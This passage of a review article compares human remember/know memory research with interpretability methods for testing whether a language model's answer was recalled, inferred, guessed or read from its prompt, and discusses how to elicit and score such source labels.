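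This model can closely match the results of Gardiner's first experiment. It assumes that the strengths of new words follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its two cut-offs are set so that new words get the observed 5% "remember" and 7% "know" responses. If studying words for rhyme raises their average strength by 1.24, the model predicts 34% "remember" and 18% "know" responses; the observed figures were 35% and 17%. If studying them for meaning raises it by 2.06, the model predicts 66% and 15%; the observed figures were 65% and 17%.

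As memories get stronger, some words move from "new" to "know" and about as many move from "know" to "remember", so the number of "know" responses hardly changes. This undermines Gardiner's argument that weak memories should also have benefited, since they did benefit but many of them then received a different label. The same mechanism can explain why Rajaram (1993), in *Remembering and knowing*, found that studying words for meaning, or seeing pictures instead of words, increased "remember" responses and reduced "know" responses.

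If this account is right, "remember" and "know" are only confidence ratings, and a person could label their memories consistently without having any information about which process produced them. In his second experiment, Gardiner rotated the words so that some participants generated a word that others had read. Both groups could answer that the word was old, but those who had generated it labelled that answer "remember" more often. Generating a word also strengthens the memory of it, so the difference may reflect either the process or the strength of the memory. A comparison of labels for the same answer is therefore more convincing if it also holds confidence constant.

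John Wixted has defended a version of the objection that accepts both processes. He argues that recollection, like familiarity, varies by degree, and that people add the two into one overall strength and base their decision on it. Two processes could then exist in the brain even though a single scale is enough to explain when people call a word old.

### Can the labels come apart from confidence?

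Supporters of the two-process account have tried several ways to separate the labels from confidence. The instructions in *Familiarity, but not Recollection, Supports the Between-Subject Production Effect in Recognition Memory* stressed that "know" was not just for low-confidence answers. *When Memory and Metamemory Align* used "Type 1" and "Type 2" memory instead, so that the everyday meanings of the original words wouldn't confuse participants. These measures may help, but participants can still fall back on confidence if they find it hard to tell the two experiences apart.

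Düzel, Yonelinas and colleagues (1997), in *Event-related brain potential correlates of two states of conscious awareness in memory*, recorded electrical brain signals while people made remember/know judgements. The signals differed between the two labels, but were similar whether people recognised a word correctly or only believed they had seen it. So the labels reflected a real difference in the participants' state, even for false memories. That difference could still be one of memory strength, because a stronger memory signal may also look different in a recording. Researchers also disagree about what the state is. Tulving tied remembering to "autonoetic consciousness", the awareness of oneself in the past, but De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, argues that this concept lacks validity.

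The strongest evidence seemed to come from an experiment Gardiner and Rosalind Java published in 1990. Twenty participants studied 15 words and 15 word-like nonwords, and took a recognition test the next day. They labeled 28% of the studied words "remember" and 16% "know", compared with 19% and 30% of the studied nonwords. The labels for unstudied words and unstudied nonwords were almost identical.

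A single scale has trouble explaining this pattern. Participants recognised similar shares of the words and the nonwords, so their memories of the two should have been about equally strong and received similar labels. They might have used different cut-offs for nonwords, but then the labels for new items should have differed too. When Dunn fitted a single-scale model to the data, it predicted only half of the difference between "remember" and "know" for old words. When Gardiner and Java had participants choose between "sure" and "unsure" instead, the reversal between words and nonwords disappeared, which suggests that people weren't using "remember" and "know" to express confidence.

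Haaf and colleagues tried to replicate the result in two laboratories whose leaders disagreed about whether there are two processes. They ran three remember/know experiments with more than 50 participants each, at least two and a half times as many as in the original, and used more words. They didn't find the reversal in any of them:

| Experiment | Old words: "remember" / "know" | Old nonwords: "remember" / "know" |
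|---|---|---|
| Gardiner and Java | 28% / 16% | 19% / 30% |
| Replication, original-style instructions | 35% / 30% | 36% / 28% |
| Replication, reworded instructions | 35% / 31% | 32% / 32% |
| Replication, "know" explained as possibly certain | 35% / 29% | 42% / 26% |

In the last replication, the difference even went slightly the other way. The researchers had specified statistical models for both outcomes before collecting data. In two of the experiments, the results were about 12 times as likely if words and nonwords receive the same labels as if Gardiner and Java's pattern is real. In the experiment with reworded instructions, they were only about twice as likely, which is weak evidence. The team did replicate the "sure"/"unsure" version, so their procedure could reproduce at least one of the original findings.

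Unlike the original, the replications had participants wait ten minutes instead of a day and showed them the test items one at a time. Haaf and colleagues argue that a basic property of memory shouldn't depend on such details, and think the original result was probably noise. The replications didn't offer a "guess" option, and offering one might have kept guesses out of the "know" responses.

Some of their participants also wrote "remember" for almost every word they recognised, while others almost always wrote "know". People differed much less when the labels were "sure" and "unsure". The researchers suspect that many participants have only a vague idea of what "remember" and "know" mean. Explaining a distinction in words may therefore not be enough for people to apply it to their own memories.

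Researchers still disagree about whether recollection and familiarity are separate processes. Two-process theorists cite the curves, differences in speed and patients with memory disorders, while single-process theorists explain many of these findings differently. But the failed replications removed what Haaf and colleagues considered the best direct evidence from the labels. Even if the processes are separate, a "remember" label may not reliably identify either one.

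### Knowing the source without remembering

Researchers often treat a correct source judgement as a sign of recollection. If someone can say they heard a word rather than read it, they seem to have retrieved a detail of the occasion. On this view, correct source judgements should mostly accompany "remember" responses.

In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel (2002) ran two experiments in which they asked participants for a word's source and then whether they remembered or just knew the word. A high proportion of the correct source judgements came with "know" responses. The researchers concluded that people can use partial information to identify a memory's source, even when the memory isn't clear or detailed enough to feel like remembering.

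Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, but the result fits the source-monitoring framework, in which people infer a source from cues. *Event-related potential (ERP) evidence for varied recollection during source monitoring* (2008) notes that the framework allows recollection to vary by degree. Someone with a faint impression of a woman's voice may be able to choose between a male and a female speaker without remembering the moment she said the word.

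Source memory and recollection therefore overlap, but a person can have one without the other. They may correctly say that they heard a word but label it "know", or vividly remember a thought they had about the word but get the word's source wrong. This also complicates process dissociation. If participants reject a word because of a vague impression of reading it, the rejection counts as recollection in the equations, even though the participants might have labeled the word "know".

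People can have usable information about where a memory came from even when they don't feel that they remember it. A single source label such as "know" can hide this information, but a direct question about the source reveals it.

### Guessing, intuition, rules and memory

The closest human counterpart to "recalled", "inferred" and "guessed" comes from research on how people learn patterns without being able to describe them. Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, used a task called artificial grammar learning. Participants study strings of letters such as "XMMXM" and "VVTRVM". They learn only afterwards that the strings follow a complex set of rules, and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. People typically get about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing, even though they often can't explain their answers.

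After each judgement, participants reported its basis by choosing one of these options:

- Guess: the judgement seemed to have no basis, and they might as well have flipped a coin.
- Intuition: they had some confidence in the judgement but no idea why it was right.
- Rules: they based it on a rule from the training phase that they could state if asked.
- Memory: they based it on memory of particular strings or parts of strings.
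- Pre-existing knowledge: they relied on something they already knew about letter patterns. Hardly anyone chose this, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

"Memory" corresponds roughly to "recalled", and "rules" to "inferred". "Intuition" has no equivalent among the three labels. It would fit the answer of a person who feels sure that someone called Lindgren is Swedish but can't say why.

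The options are based on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Judgement knowledge is knowing that a string follows the rules, and structural knowledge is knowing what makes it do so. Native English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks, so they are aware of their judgement knowledge but not of their structural knowledge. Dienes and Scott call this intuition. When people are unaware of both, they feel they are guessing.

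This distinction also shows a limit of process dissociation. An English speaker can deliberately produce ungrammatical sentences without consciously knowing the rules, and so would pass an exclusion test. Being able to control an answer shows that people know something about whether it is right, but not that they know where it came from. In one experiment, Fu, Dienes and Fu (*Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?*) found that people who could control their use of judgement knowledge also reported having it.

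### Checking the attributions against performance

Because Dienes and Scott couldn't observe how participants reached any particular judgement, they checked whether judgements with different attributions differed in ways that theories of learning would predict.

In their first experiment, 25 participants judged the same 58 strings twice. They attributed 81% of their judgements to guessing or intuition and 19% to rules or memory. Among participants who used both kinds of attribution, judgements attributed to rules or memory were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for guesses and intuitions. But participants may simply have chosen "rules" or "memory" when they felt confident.

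The repeated strings allowed a better check. Someone who consciously applies a wrong rule should make the same mistake both times, while someone who relies on a vague sense of the pattern should be less consistent. Participants did repeat their mistakes more often when they had attributed both judgements to rules or memory, even though they were more accurate overall. An ordinary confidence rating wouldn't obviously lead to this prediction, since we would expect confident answers to be right more often, not wrong more consistently. However, only ten participants provided enough data for the comparison.

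The second experiment varied how 80 people learned the strings. Half tried to memorise them and half searched for rules. In each group, half also called out random numbers in time with a metronome, which makes conscious reasoning harder. All 80 then judged new strings, rated their confidence from 50% to 100% and reported the basis of each judgement.

Neither calling out numbers nor searching for rules had a clear effect on overall accuracy or on how well confidence predicted it, but both changed the attributions. Calling out numbers cut the share of judgements attributed to rules from 22% to 11% among those who memorised, and from 31% to 15% among those who searched for rules. It also reduced the combined share for rules and memory from 49% to 40%, while searching for rules raised that share from 40% to 50%. Both changes in the combined share were only just significant, on tests for a change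 in the expected direction.

Accuracy also varied with the attributions. Guesses and intuitions were right about 60% of the time, however people had learned the strings. Judgements attributed to rules or memory were generally right more than 70% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 60% when people had searched for rules while calling out numbers. The attributions could therefore be used to identify judgements that depended on conscious effort during learning, which had not been possible with confidence ratings alone.

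The attributions still overlapped a good deal with confidence. Average confidence was 56% for guesses, 66% for intuitions, 74% for rules and 76% for memory. Because rules and memory were so close and behaved similarly in most tests, the researchers combined them for much of the analysis. They note that the two can be hard to tell apart, because someone who remembers a string that started with "XX" also knows that strings can start with "XX". The evidence for a difference between having a reason and not having one is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between recalling and inferring.

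The "guess" label was also partly wrong about how participants had reached their judgements, although it described how those judgements felt. When participants said they were guessing and rated their confidence at 50%, they were right 57% of the time. Something they had learned must have influenced these judgements, even though they sincerely reported that nothing had.

Later studies haven't settled how many kinds of unconscious knowledge there are. Dienes and Scott found that guesses and intuitions behaved alike, but *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections* found that people were best at applying what they had learned to a new domain when they relied on intuition. An earlier study had found such transfer only for judgements that people called random. Researchers also disagree about familiarity. Dienes and Scott hold that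 people who rely on it are aware of what their judgement rests on, while *Facial beauty affects implicit and explicit learning of men and women differently* groups it with intuition, where people lack that awareness.

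## How to find out which process produced a model's answer

To score a source label, a researcher needs separate evidence of how the model produced the claim. In the memory experiments, the researchers chose which words participants would read and which they would complete, so they knew the right labels in advance. Model developers have no such record of what a model will retrieve or work out. But researchers can ask a model the same question in many different ways, and they can read and change its activations while it answers. They have used these techniques to build several methods, each of which covers only part of the distinction between recalled, inferred and guessed answers.

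### Sorting answers by behaviour

Earlier studies of how models recall facts often treated every correct answer as recall. Saynova and colleagues developed a recipe called PRISM to find clearer examples. It requires a model whose next-token probabilities are visible, a list of facts, and several phrasings of each question, such as "X was born in" and "X is originally from". The researchers used seven kinds of fact, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, with at least five phrasings for each. They looked at the three tokens the model considered most likely after each phrasing, and selected examples of four categories:

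| Category | How the researchers select examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | A Wikipedia sentence, cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | A real but obscure subject, and an answer of the right type that appears for only one phrasing | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) |
| Heuristics | An invented subject, and an answer that appears for at least five phrasings and fits one surface cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" |
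| Exact recall | A well-known subject, and a correct answer that appears for at least five phrasings and fits no surface cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

Generic text serves as a comparison because the model isn't stating a fact in it. The researchers used a subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019 to judge how well known it was, because earlier work had found that models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects.

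The researchers checked for three surface cues. To test whether a name suggests a country, they had the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:". If its original answer was among the ten most likely completions, they marked that answer as name-based. To test whether the wording alone suggests an answer, they replaced the name in the original prompt with "He" or "She" and checked whether the same answer was among the ten most likely completions. The third cue is text shared by the subject and the answer, as when Llama 2 completed "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim".

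PRISM's firmest evidence comes from invented subjects. A model can't have stored a fact about a person who doesn't exist, so a consistent answer about them must come from something else. Yet the checks for cues found none in 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's consistent predictions about invented subjects. For example, GPT-2 XL connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, possibly because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. If she had been a real philosopher, the cue checks alone would not have distinguished this answer from recall.

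PRISM discards ambiguous answers. The researchers say they want high-quality examples of each category and don't intend to classify every answer. Astrid Lindgren, the example they use to introduce the problem, is famous enough for the recall category, but a model would probably list Sweden among the countries where her name is common. The name check would then remove her, leaving the example unresolved.

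PRISM's categories also depend on confidence. It measures confidence by how consistent an answer is across phrasings, and defines guesswork as an answer without that consistency. A model that wrote "guessed" whenever it was unsure would match PRISM's labels even if it had no information about its own processing. PRISM could also classify a weakly stored fact as a guess if the model can retrieve it from only one phrasing.

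Comparing recalled answers with heuristic ones avoids much of this problem, because both have to be consistent. But the recalled answers are about well-known subjects and the heuristic ones are about invented subjects, so a model could match PRISM's categories by writing "recalled" whenever a name is familiar. To rule this out, a test would need recalled and inferred answers about equally familiar subjects.

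PRISM still shows what goes wrong without such checks. Saynova and colleagues applied them to CounterFact, a dataset that Kevin Meng and colleagues used in an influential 2022 study of where models store facts. Of the 1,209 facts in it that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the checks marked 510 as probably heuristic, mostly because the wording gave the answer away. In one prompt, for instance, a person's field of expertise is "quantum", so "physics" is the obvious next word whoever the person is.

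The model was also unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts because their subjects were too obscure, and 172 of the facts had both problems. Only 478 facts, or about 40%, passed both checks, and some of those may have been guesses. CounterFact has just one phrasing per fact, so the researchers couldn't test whether the model answered consistently across phrasings.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so these proportions are weak evidence about current models. Researchers would have to repeat the selection for each new model anyway, because models differ in what they store and which cues they rely on.

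### Following an answer through the layers

If recalled, heuristic and guessed answers come from different processes, they should also look different inside the model. Saynova and colleagues tested this with causal tracing, a technique that Meng and colleagues introduced. It measures how much each part of the computation contributes to an answer:

1. The researcher runs the model normally and saves its activations. Suppose it gives "Singapore" a probability of 60% after "Thomas Ong is a citizen of".
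2. The researcher runs it again with random noise added to the name. The probability of "Singapore" might fall to 10%.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run, but restores one saved activation at a particular token and layer. If the probability rises to 40%, this activation has recovered 30 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 60%.

Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where the important computation takes place. For exact recall, the map had a clear peak in the middle layers at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues had interpreted such a peak as the place where the model retrieves a stored fact. For guesses and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristic answers, no single position was decisive.

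The researchers then mixed recalled, heuristic and guessed answers in roughly equal numbers. The map of this mixture again showed the peak associated with recall, although about two thirds of the answers weren't recalled. A study that reports only averages can therefore show an apparent signature of recall even when most of the answers were produced in other ways.

The researchers also blocked the last token of the prompt from using information at the name. This reduced the probability of recalled answers by up to 80%, guesses by about 40%, and generic text by only 7%. The probability of heuristic answers barely fell. That makes sense for answers that follow from the wording, but it is odd for answers that supposedly come from the name, and the researchers say the small drop for these needs further analysis.

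The maps differ enough for a small neural network to sort individual answers into the four categories. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random choice. Generic text was the easiest category to identify, but source labels don't have to distinguish it. On answers from the other three categories, the network was right 67% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 73% for Llama 2 7B. With GPT-2 XL, it mistook 52 of 250 recalled answers for heuristic ones.

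With a better classifier of this kind, researchers could estimate the process behind a single answer and compare that estimate with the model's label. But the network learned its categories from PRISM, so it may partly be detecting familiar names or high confidence rather than the process. The maps also differed between high-probability and low-probability answers within the same category, which suggests that sorting by consistency hadn't fully separated the processes.

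### Telling recall from reasoning

PRISM has no category for answers that a model works out in several steps. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), Hong, Zhou and colleagues looked for an internal difference between recall and reasoning in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model one group of questions that relied mostly on reasoning, such as maths problems, and another that relied mostly on memory, such as questions about capital cities.

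The activations at a given layer form a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers recorded this point at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer. They calculated the average point for each group and subtracted one from the other:

direction = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

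The result is an arrow from the typical memory question to the typical reasoning question. The researchers placed each new question by measuring how far along this arrow the model's activations for it lay. Reasoning and memory questions fell mostly on opposite sides of a boundary, especially in the middle layers. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

The direction also affects the model's answers. The researchers added a multiple of it to the activations for reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple for memory questions, after tuning the amount on separate examples. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 33.4% to 35.6% on a set of factual questions. Most other combinations of model and dataset also improved, though some barely changed.

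For source labels, the weakness is how the researchers formed the two groups. They sorted most questions by dataset and had GPT-4o rate the rest by how much reasoning each seemed to need, so the groups reflect the type of question. A maths problem would count as reasoning even if the model had memorised it along with its solution. A source label has to separate recall from inference even when the question is the same.

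One of their experiments used GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems so that a memorised solution no longer works. When the researchers pushed activations away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the changed problems than on the originals, and a small push slightly improved accuracy on the originals. They suspect that the models had seen the original problems in training and answered some of them from memory. Comparing a problem with altered versions of itself is a better test of recall than comparing maths with geography, but it still gives a result for a whole set of answers rather than for each one.

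Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much of the separation could come from the wording of the questions. He used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction identified the type of question with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 96%.

The separation was also almost perfect in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Nabi suggests that the early layers may reflect only vocabulary and format. Hong and colleagues' direction worked across English and Chinese, several subjects, and both multiple-choice and open questions, so a few telltale words are unlikely to explain it. But the direction could still represent the type of question.

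Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further on maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The two types of question remained easy to separate, but the direction that separated them had changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.45 across layers. If this holds for larger models, researchers would have to rebuild such a detector whenever developers update a model, and a label test that used an outdated detector could fail without anyone noticing.

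There may be no single correct direction, even within one version of the model. Nabi calculated a second direction by training a classifier. Both directions separated the questions almost perfectly, but their similarity fell to about 0.73 in the middle layers.

*Reason to Rote* reports that memorisation can reuse the circuits a model uses to generalise. A model might then run much of the computation for working out an answer even when it gives a memorised one, so activity in a "reasoning" circuit wouldn't be enough to show that the answer was inferred.

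Researchers have to change a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes to establish that the answer depended on that step. Anthropic's researchers did this in the Dallas example when they replaced Texas with California inside Claude. This method works for a single answer and doesn't depend on how confident the model is. But researchers have to know which step to look for and how to find it in the model's activations, so the method is hard to apply to thousands of varied claims.

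### Prompt or weights?

Researchers have made more progress in telling whether an answer comes from the prompt or from the weights. This helps check a fourth label, for claims that a model reads in a document, but it doesn't separate recalled, inferred and guessed answers, which can all come from the weights.

One way to do this is to put a false statement in the prompt. If the prompt claims that Lindgren was born in Norway, the answer "Norway" must have come from the prompt, whereas "Sweden" points to the weights. The researcher therefore doesn't need to look inside the model. But because the two sources produce different answers, this method can't test whether the model labels the same answer differently when its source differs. A model would pass even if it chose its labels merely by checking its claims against the prompt.

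Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such conflicts also mix up two questions: which source a model uses, and how it decides between sources that disagree. They built a dataset called AttriWiki that avoids conflicts by leaving only one source available:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia and picked out names of people, places and other things.
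2. They tested in three ways whether the model could produce each name without the passage. If it succeeded even once, they counted the name as known.
3. They deleted known names from the passage, so the model had to supply them from its weights. They left unknown names in, so the model had to read them there.
4. They added a cue such as "The [description] is called ..." and recorded the activations as the model completed it.

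They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations, to tell the two groups apart. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each. The best probes combined information from several layers and scored between 0.91 and 0.96 out of 1 on a measure close to plain accuracy here. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. The wording gave some clues, because well-known and obscure names tend to come with different descriptions, but the activations contained much more information.

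The researchers tried several variations to check whether the high score came from a shortcut. When they combined facts available from the weights with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it wasn't simply choosing "prompt" whenever there was a passage. When a fact was available from both the weights and the prompt, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the prompt, so it wasn't just detecting whether the fact was available from the weights.

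The hardest test used irrelevant passages that happened to contain the exact answer. A simple linear probe's score fell to 0.72. A more complex probe had done slightly better on the original data, but its score fell to 0.54, barely above chance. The simple probe therefore seems to detect more than a matching word, though the match clearly influences it. The researchers also didn't check that the passages were irrelevant, so some of these answers may have come from the prompt.

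Brink and colleagues also found that models made more errors when they relied on the wrong source. The risk of an error rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of the stored knowledge it needed, and by about 30% when it relied on stored knowledge although the passage held the answer. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, so even a perfect source label wouldn't identify all the errors.

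An easier method is to work by elimination, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. *From Storage to Access* (2026) examined facts that models had added to material retrieved for them. GPT-4o judged whether each fact could be derived from that material, and the researchers attributed those that couldn't to the weights. These made up 80% to 96% of the added facts, depending on the model. The method assumes that a model takes a fact from the retrieved material whenever it could have done so. It also puts everything from exact recall to pure invention into one category, "from the weights".

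### When the document was already in the training data

Reading is hardest to distinguish from remembering when a model is given a document that it also saw during training, because it can produce the same sentence either way. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls its approach to this problem Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological theory.

In one study, researchers ran each model on the same task with and without a passage, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference shows how the passage changes the model's computation. They expected this change to look different if the model had already seen the passage in training, so they trained a classifier to tell the two cases apart. The main experiment used 250 Wikipedia passages and nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

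The results are given as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method that compares two runs scored between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. The best likelihood methods, which use how probable the model finds the text, scored 0.55 to 0.60. They had less information, since they used the text alone and not the comparison between two runs.

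However, the classifier only detects whether the model has encountered a document before. If it has, the model could answer from memory, but it could also take the answer from the copy of the document in its prompt. Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't certify the source of any individual output, so researchers can't use it to mark a particular "recalled" label as right or wrong.

The classifier may also not detect prior exposure. The "seen" passages come from Wikipedia before 20 March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after 1 February 2018. But the models came out in 2024, and Brink and colleagues note that the same model families were trained on Wikipedia, so the models may well have seen many of the "unseen" passages too. In that case, the classifier would partly be separating older texts from newer ones. Yu and colleagues showed that the results mostly held up when the passages were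 on similar topics, but matching the topics doesn't remove differences in date. The method also did well on a dataset of books but failed on another Wikipedia dataset, which Yu and colleagues consider flawed.

### Controlling what a model learns

Researchers can avoid such doubts by doing part of the training themselves. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and held back a second collection. They then looked for questions that the original model got wrong but the trained copy answered correctly without any documents. The extra training had evidently supplied what the model needed to answer those questions.

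They used this set-up to test four methods of context attribution, which estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. Most of these methods remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This fails when the model learned the same information in training. The answer then stays the same without the passage, so the passage looks irrelevant even if it fully supports the answer.

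Trinh and colleagues gave the models prompts that combined three passages from the training documents with three based on the held-back ones. They adapted each method to label a passage's contribution as coming from the weights or from the prompt. The best method labelled 52% of the passages correctly, which is not noticeably better than the 50% expected by chance.

The result is evidence against methods that rely on removing text, but the labels in this test could also be wrong. A passage counted as "weights" if its text had been in the extra training, even though the model could still have read that passage in the prompt and used it. From the training, a researcher knows only which sources were available for an answer and still has to find out which one the model used.

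Controlled training could also provide a direct test of "recalled" against "inferred". An experimenter would invent a person, Ada Merrin, whose name gives no clue to her country, and then proceed as follows:

1. Check that the original model doesn't say that Merrin was born in Peru.
2. Train one copy of the model on "Ada Merrin was born in Peru".
3. Train another copy on "Ada Merrin was born in Tolvet" and "Tolvet is a town in Peru", using an invented town.
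4. Ask both copies for her country of birth and for a source label.

If both copies answer "Peru", the first should write "recalled" and the second "inferred". The question, the answer and Merrin's obscurity are the same for both copies, so a correct label can't come from general knowledge of which facts people remember. A third copy, trained on neither version, would provide guesses, and the experimenter would keep only those that happened to be "Peru".

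The experiment would need many invented people. Each copy of the model should learn some facts directly and infer others from premises, and the facts one copy learns directly should be the ones the other infers. Memory researchers similarly rotate which words participants read and which they complete. Otherwise, a difference between the copies might only reflect one copy's general preference for the word "recalled". The experimenter would also have to compare answers given with equal confidence, since a model may be more confident about facts it learned directly.

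The second copy might fail to infer the answer from its two facts, which would leave no inferred answer to label. Nabi cites Berglund and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

The opposite problem, which is harder to notice, is that the second copy might form a direct link between Merrin and Peru during training and later retrieve it. The right label would then be "recalled", even though no training sentence stated the fact. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to change the model's representation of the town as it answers, as in the Dallas example, and check whether the country in its answer changes too.

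### Tracing an answer to the training data

Once a model is trained, researchers can try to trace an answer back to the training data. Trinh and colleagues describe two senses in which a source can be responsible for an answer. In the corroborative sense, the source supports what the answer says, as a citation should. In the contributive sense, the source affected the model's output. A search of the training data for "Lindgren was born in Sweden" would find corroborating sentences, but the model could have learned from them and still have relied on her name when it answered.

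Finding no match in the training data can be more informative than finding one. If no training document states a person's birthplace, the model can't have recalled it from a direct statement, so it must have inferred or guessed it. To establish this, a researcher would need the full training data and would have to search for paraphrases and statements in other languages. Trinh and colleagues chose to train their models further partly because developers of public models don't disclose their training data.

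To show that a training document contributed to an answer, researchers would retrain the model without that document and see whether the answer changes. Some of the work that Hong and colleagues review defines memorisation this way. Their own definition is that a model has memorised a problem if it fails on altered versions of that problem. They treat it as an open question whether the two definitions match.

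Retraining a large model for every claim is impractical, and even a perfect version of the test would have the same problem as removing passages from a prompt. Hundreds of documents may give Lindgren's birthplace, so removing any one of them wouldn't change the model's answer, even though the model learned the fact from documents like it. Researchers would have to remove them all, along with anything that implies the fact.

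### Answers with no single correct label

Sometimes several processes contribute to an answer, and better evidence wouldn't reveal one correct label. Suppose researchers could switch off a model's stored fact about Lindgren's birthplace, and separately remove the clue in her name. There would be four possible results:

| "Sweden" without the stored fact? | "Sweden" without the name clue? | What produced the answer |
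|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The stored fact |
| Yes | No | The name |
| Yes | Yes | Either was enough, or something else was |
| No | No | Both were necessary |

"Recalled" is correct in the first row, and "inferred" is arguably correct in the second. In the third row, removing one source at a time can't show which one the model used, and it may have used both. The probes have the same limitation when a fact is in both the prompt and the weights. Brink and colleagues' probe attributed most of these answers to the prompt, but no independent evidence shows that those attributions were correct.

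In the last row, a model may have a weak memory of the fact and a weak clue from the name, neither of which would be enough alone. An answer can also need recall and inference one after the other. In the Dallas example, the model inferred "Austin" from facts it had recalled. Hong and colleagues' programming tasks, which fell between reasoning and memory, may be similar.

A test of source labels therefore needs a rule for such answers before it begins. The strictest rule is to test only answers that have one clear source, as PRISM does. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it excludes many ordinary facts, such as the nationality of a famous Swedish author with a Swedish name. Alternatively, researchers could let a model give several labels, or a share for each, and compare these with how much the answer changes when they remove each source. They would then have to decide what share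 a model should report when either source alone would have produced the answer.

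## How source labels are elicited from models and scored

Even when researchers know which process produced an answer, they have to get a label from the model and decide how to score it. They can ask for the label before, during or after the answer, and either offer fixed options or leave the wording open. These choices affect what the model can base its label on.

### Ways to ask for a label

| Format | Example | What the model can use |
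|---|---|---|
| After the answer | "Where did your last answer come from?" | The question, the whole answer, and stored activations from both |
| With each claim | "She was born in Sweden [recalled] and spoke Swedish [inferred]." | The same, plus its labels for earlier claims |
| Before the claim | "[Recalled] She was born in Sweden." | The question, and any activations that anticipate the answer |
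| Forced choice | "Choose one: recalled, inferred, guessed." | The wording and order of the options, plus whatever the timing allows |
| Free explanation | "Explain how you arrived at Sweden." | Whatever the timing allows, plus learned patterns in how people explain themselves |

Asking for a label after the answer can't change the answer, so this format is the safest for comparing the label with how the answer was produced. But the model can base its label on what it has just written, and a single label at the end must cover every claim in a long answer.

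Labelling each claim separately avoids that problem, but each label becomes part of the text that the model continues. After three claims marked "recalled", the model may mark the fourth "recalled" only because the first three were.

If a model writes the label before the claim, it can't fit the label to the finished wording. But the label is then a prediction, and it can influence the claim. After "guessed", the model may give a vaguer answer, and after "recalled" it may add a precise date it has no information about. Researchers who use this format need to check that the model gives the same answers when they don't ask for labels.

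A forced choice, adapted from the remember/know/guess test, is easy to score. Researchers can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of relying on one generated word. But the model has to choose even when nothing fits, so the list needs an option for claims the model read in its prompt, and probably one for claims with mixed sources. The wording of the options also matters. In Williams and Lindsay's experiment, people chose "remember" more often when the alternative sounded too weak.

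In a free-form explanation, a model can say that a claim came from a mixture of recall and inference. A scorer then has to turn the explanation into a label, and a longer text gives the model more room to imitate how people explain their answers.

### Memory tests that don't ask for labels

Researchers who have adapted memory tests for language models have mostly kept the recognition part and left out the remember/know labels.

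Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing them each sentence one to three times. He then paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the studied sentence as recognised if the model's loss on it was lower. Loss is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability.

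After a single exposure, almost all the models recognised the studied sentences very accurately, even when the new sentence differed only by a synonym such as "duty" for "obligation". They easily outperformed the estimate for people from a similar experiment in 1967. Completing a sentence from its first half was harder, and most models needed three exposures to do it almost perfectly.

In Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, the studied material was in the prompt. Models read facts of the form "The [person] is in the [location]" and then answered yes or no when asked about true and recombined pairs. The researchers measured the evidence that a pair was old as

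evidence = log(probability of "old" / probability of "new").

A value of zero means that the model gives "old" and "new" equal probability. If it gives "old" a probability of 80% and "new" 20%, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. In a further experiment, the researchers increased the number of facts that shared an item, up to 20. The models still accepted nearly all the studied pairs but also accepted many more false recombinations. Cao and colleagues attribute these errors to "familiarity-like" evidence, since both halves of a recombined pair had appeared in the list.

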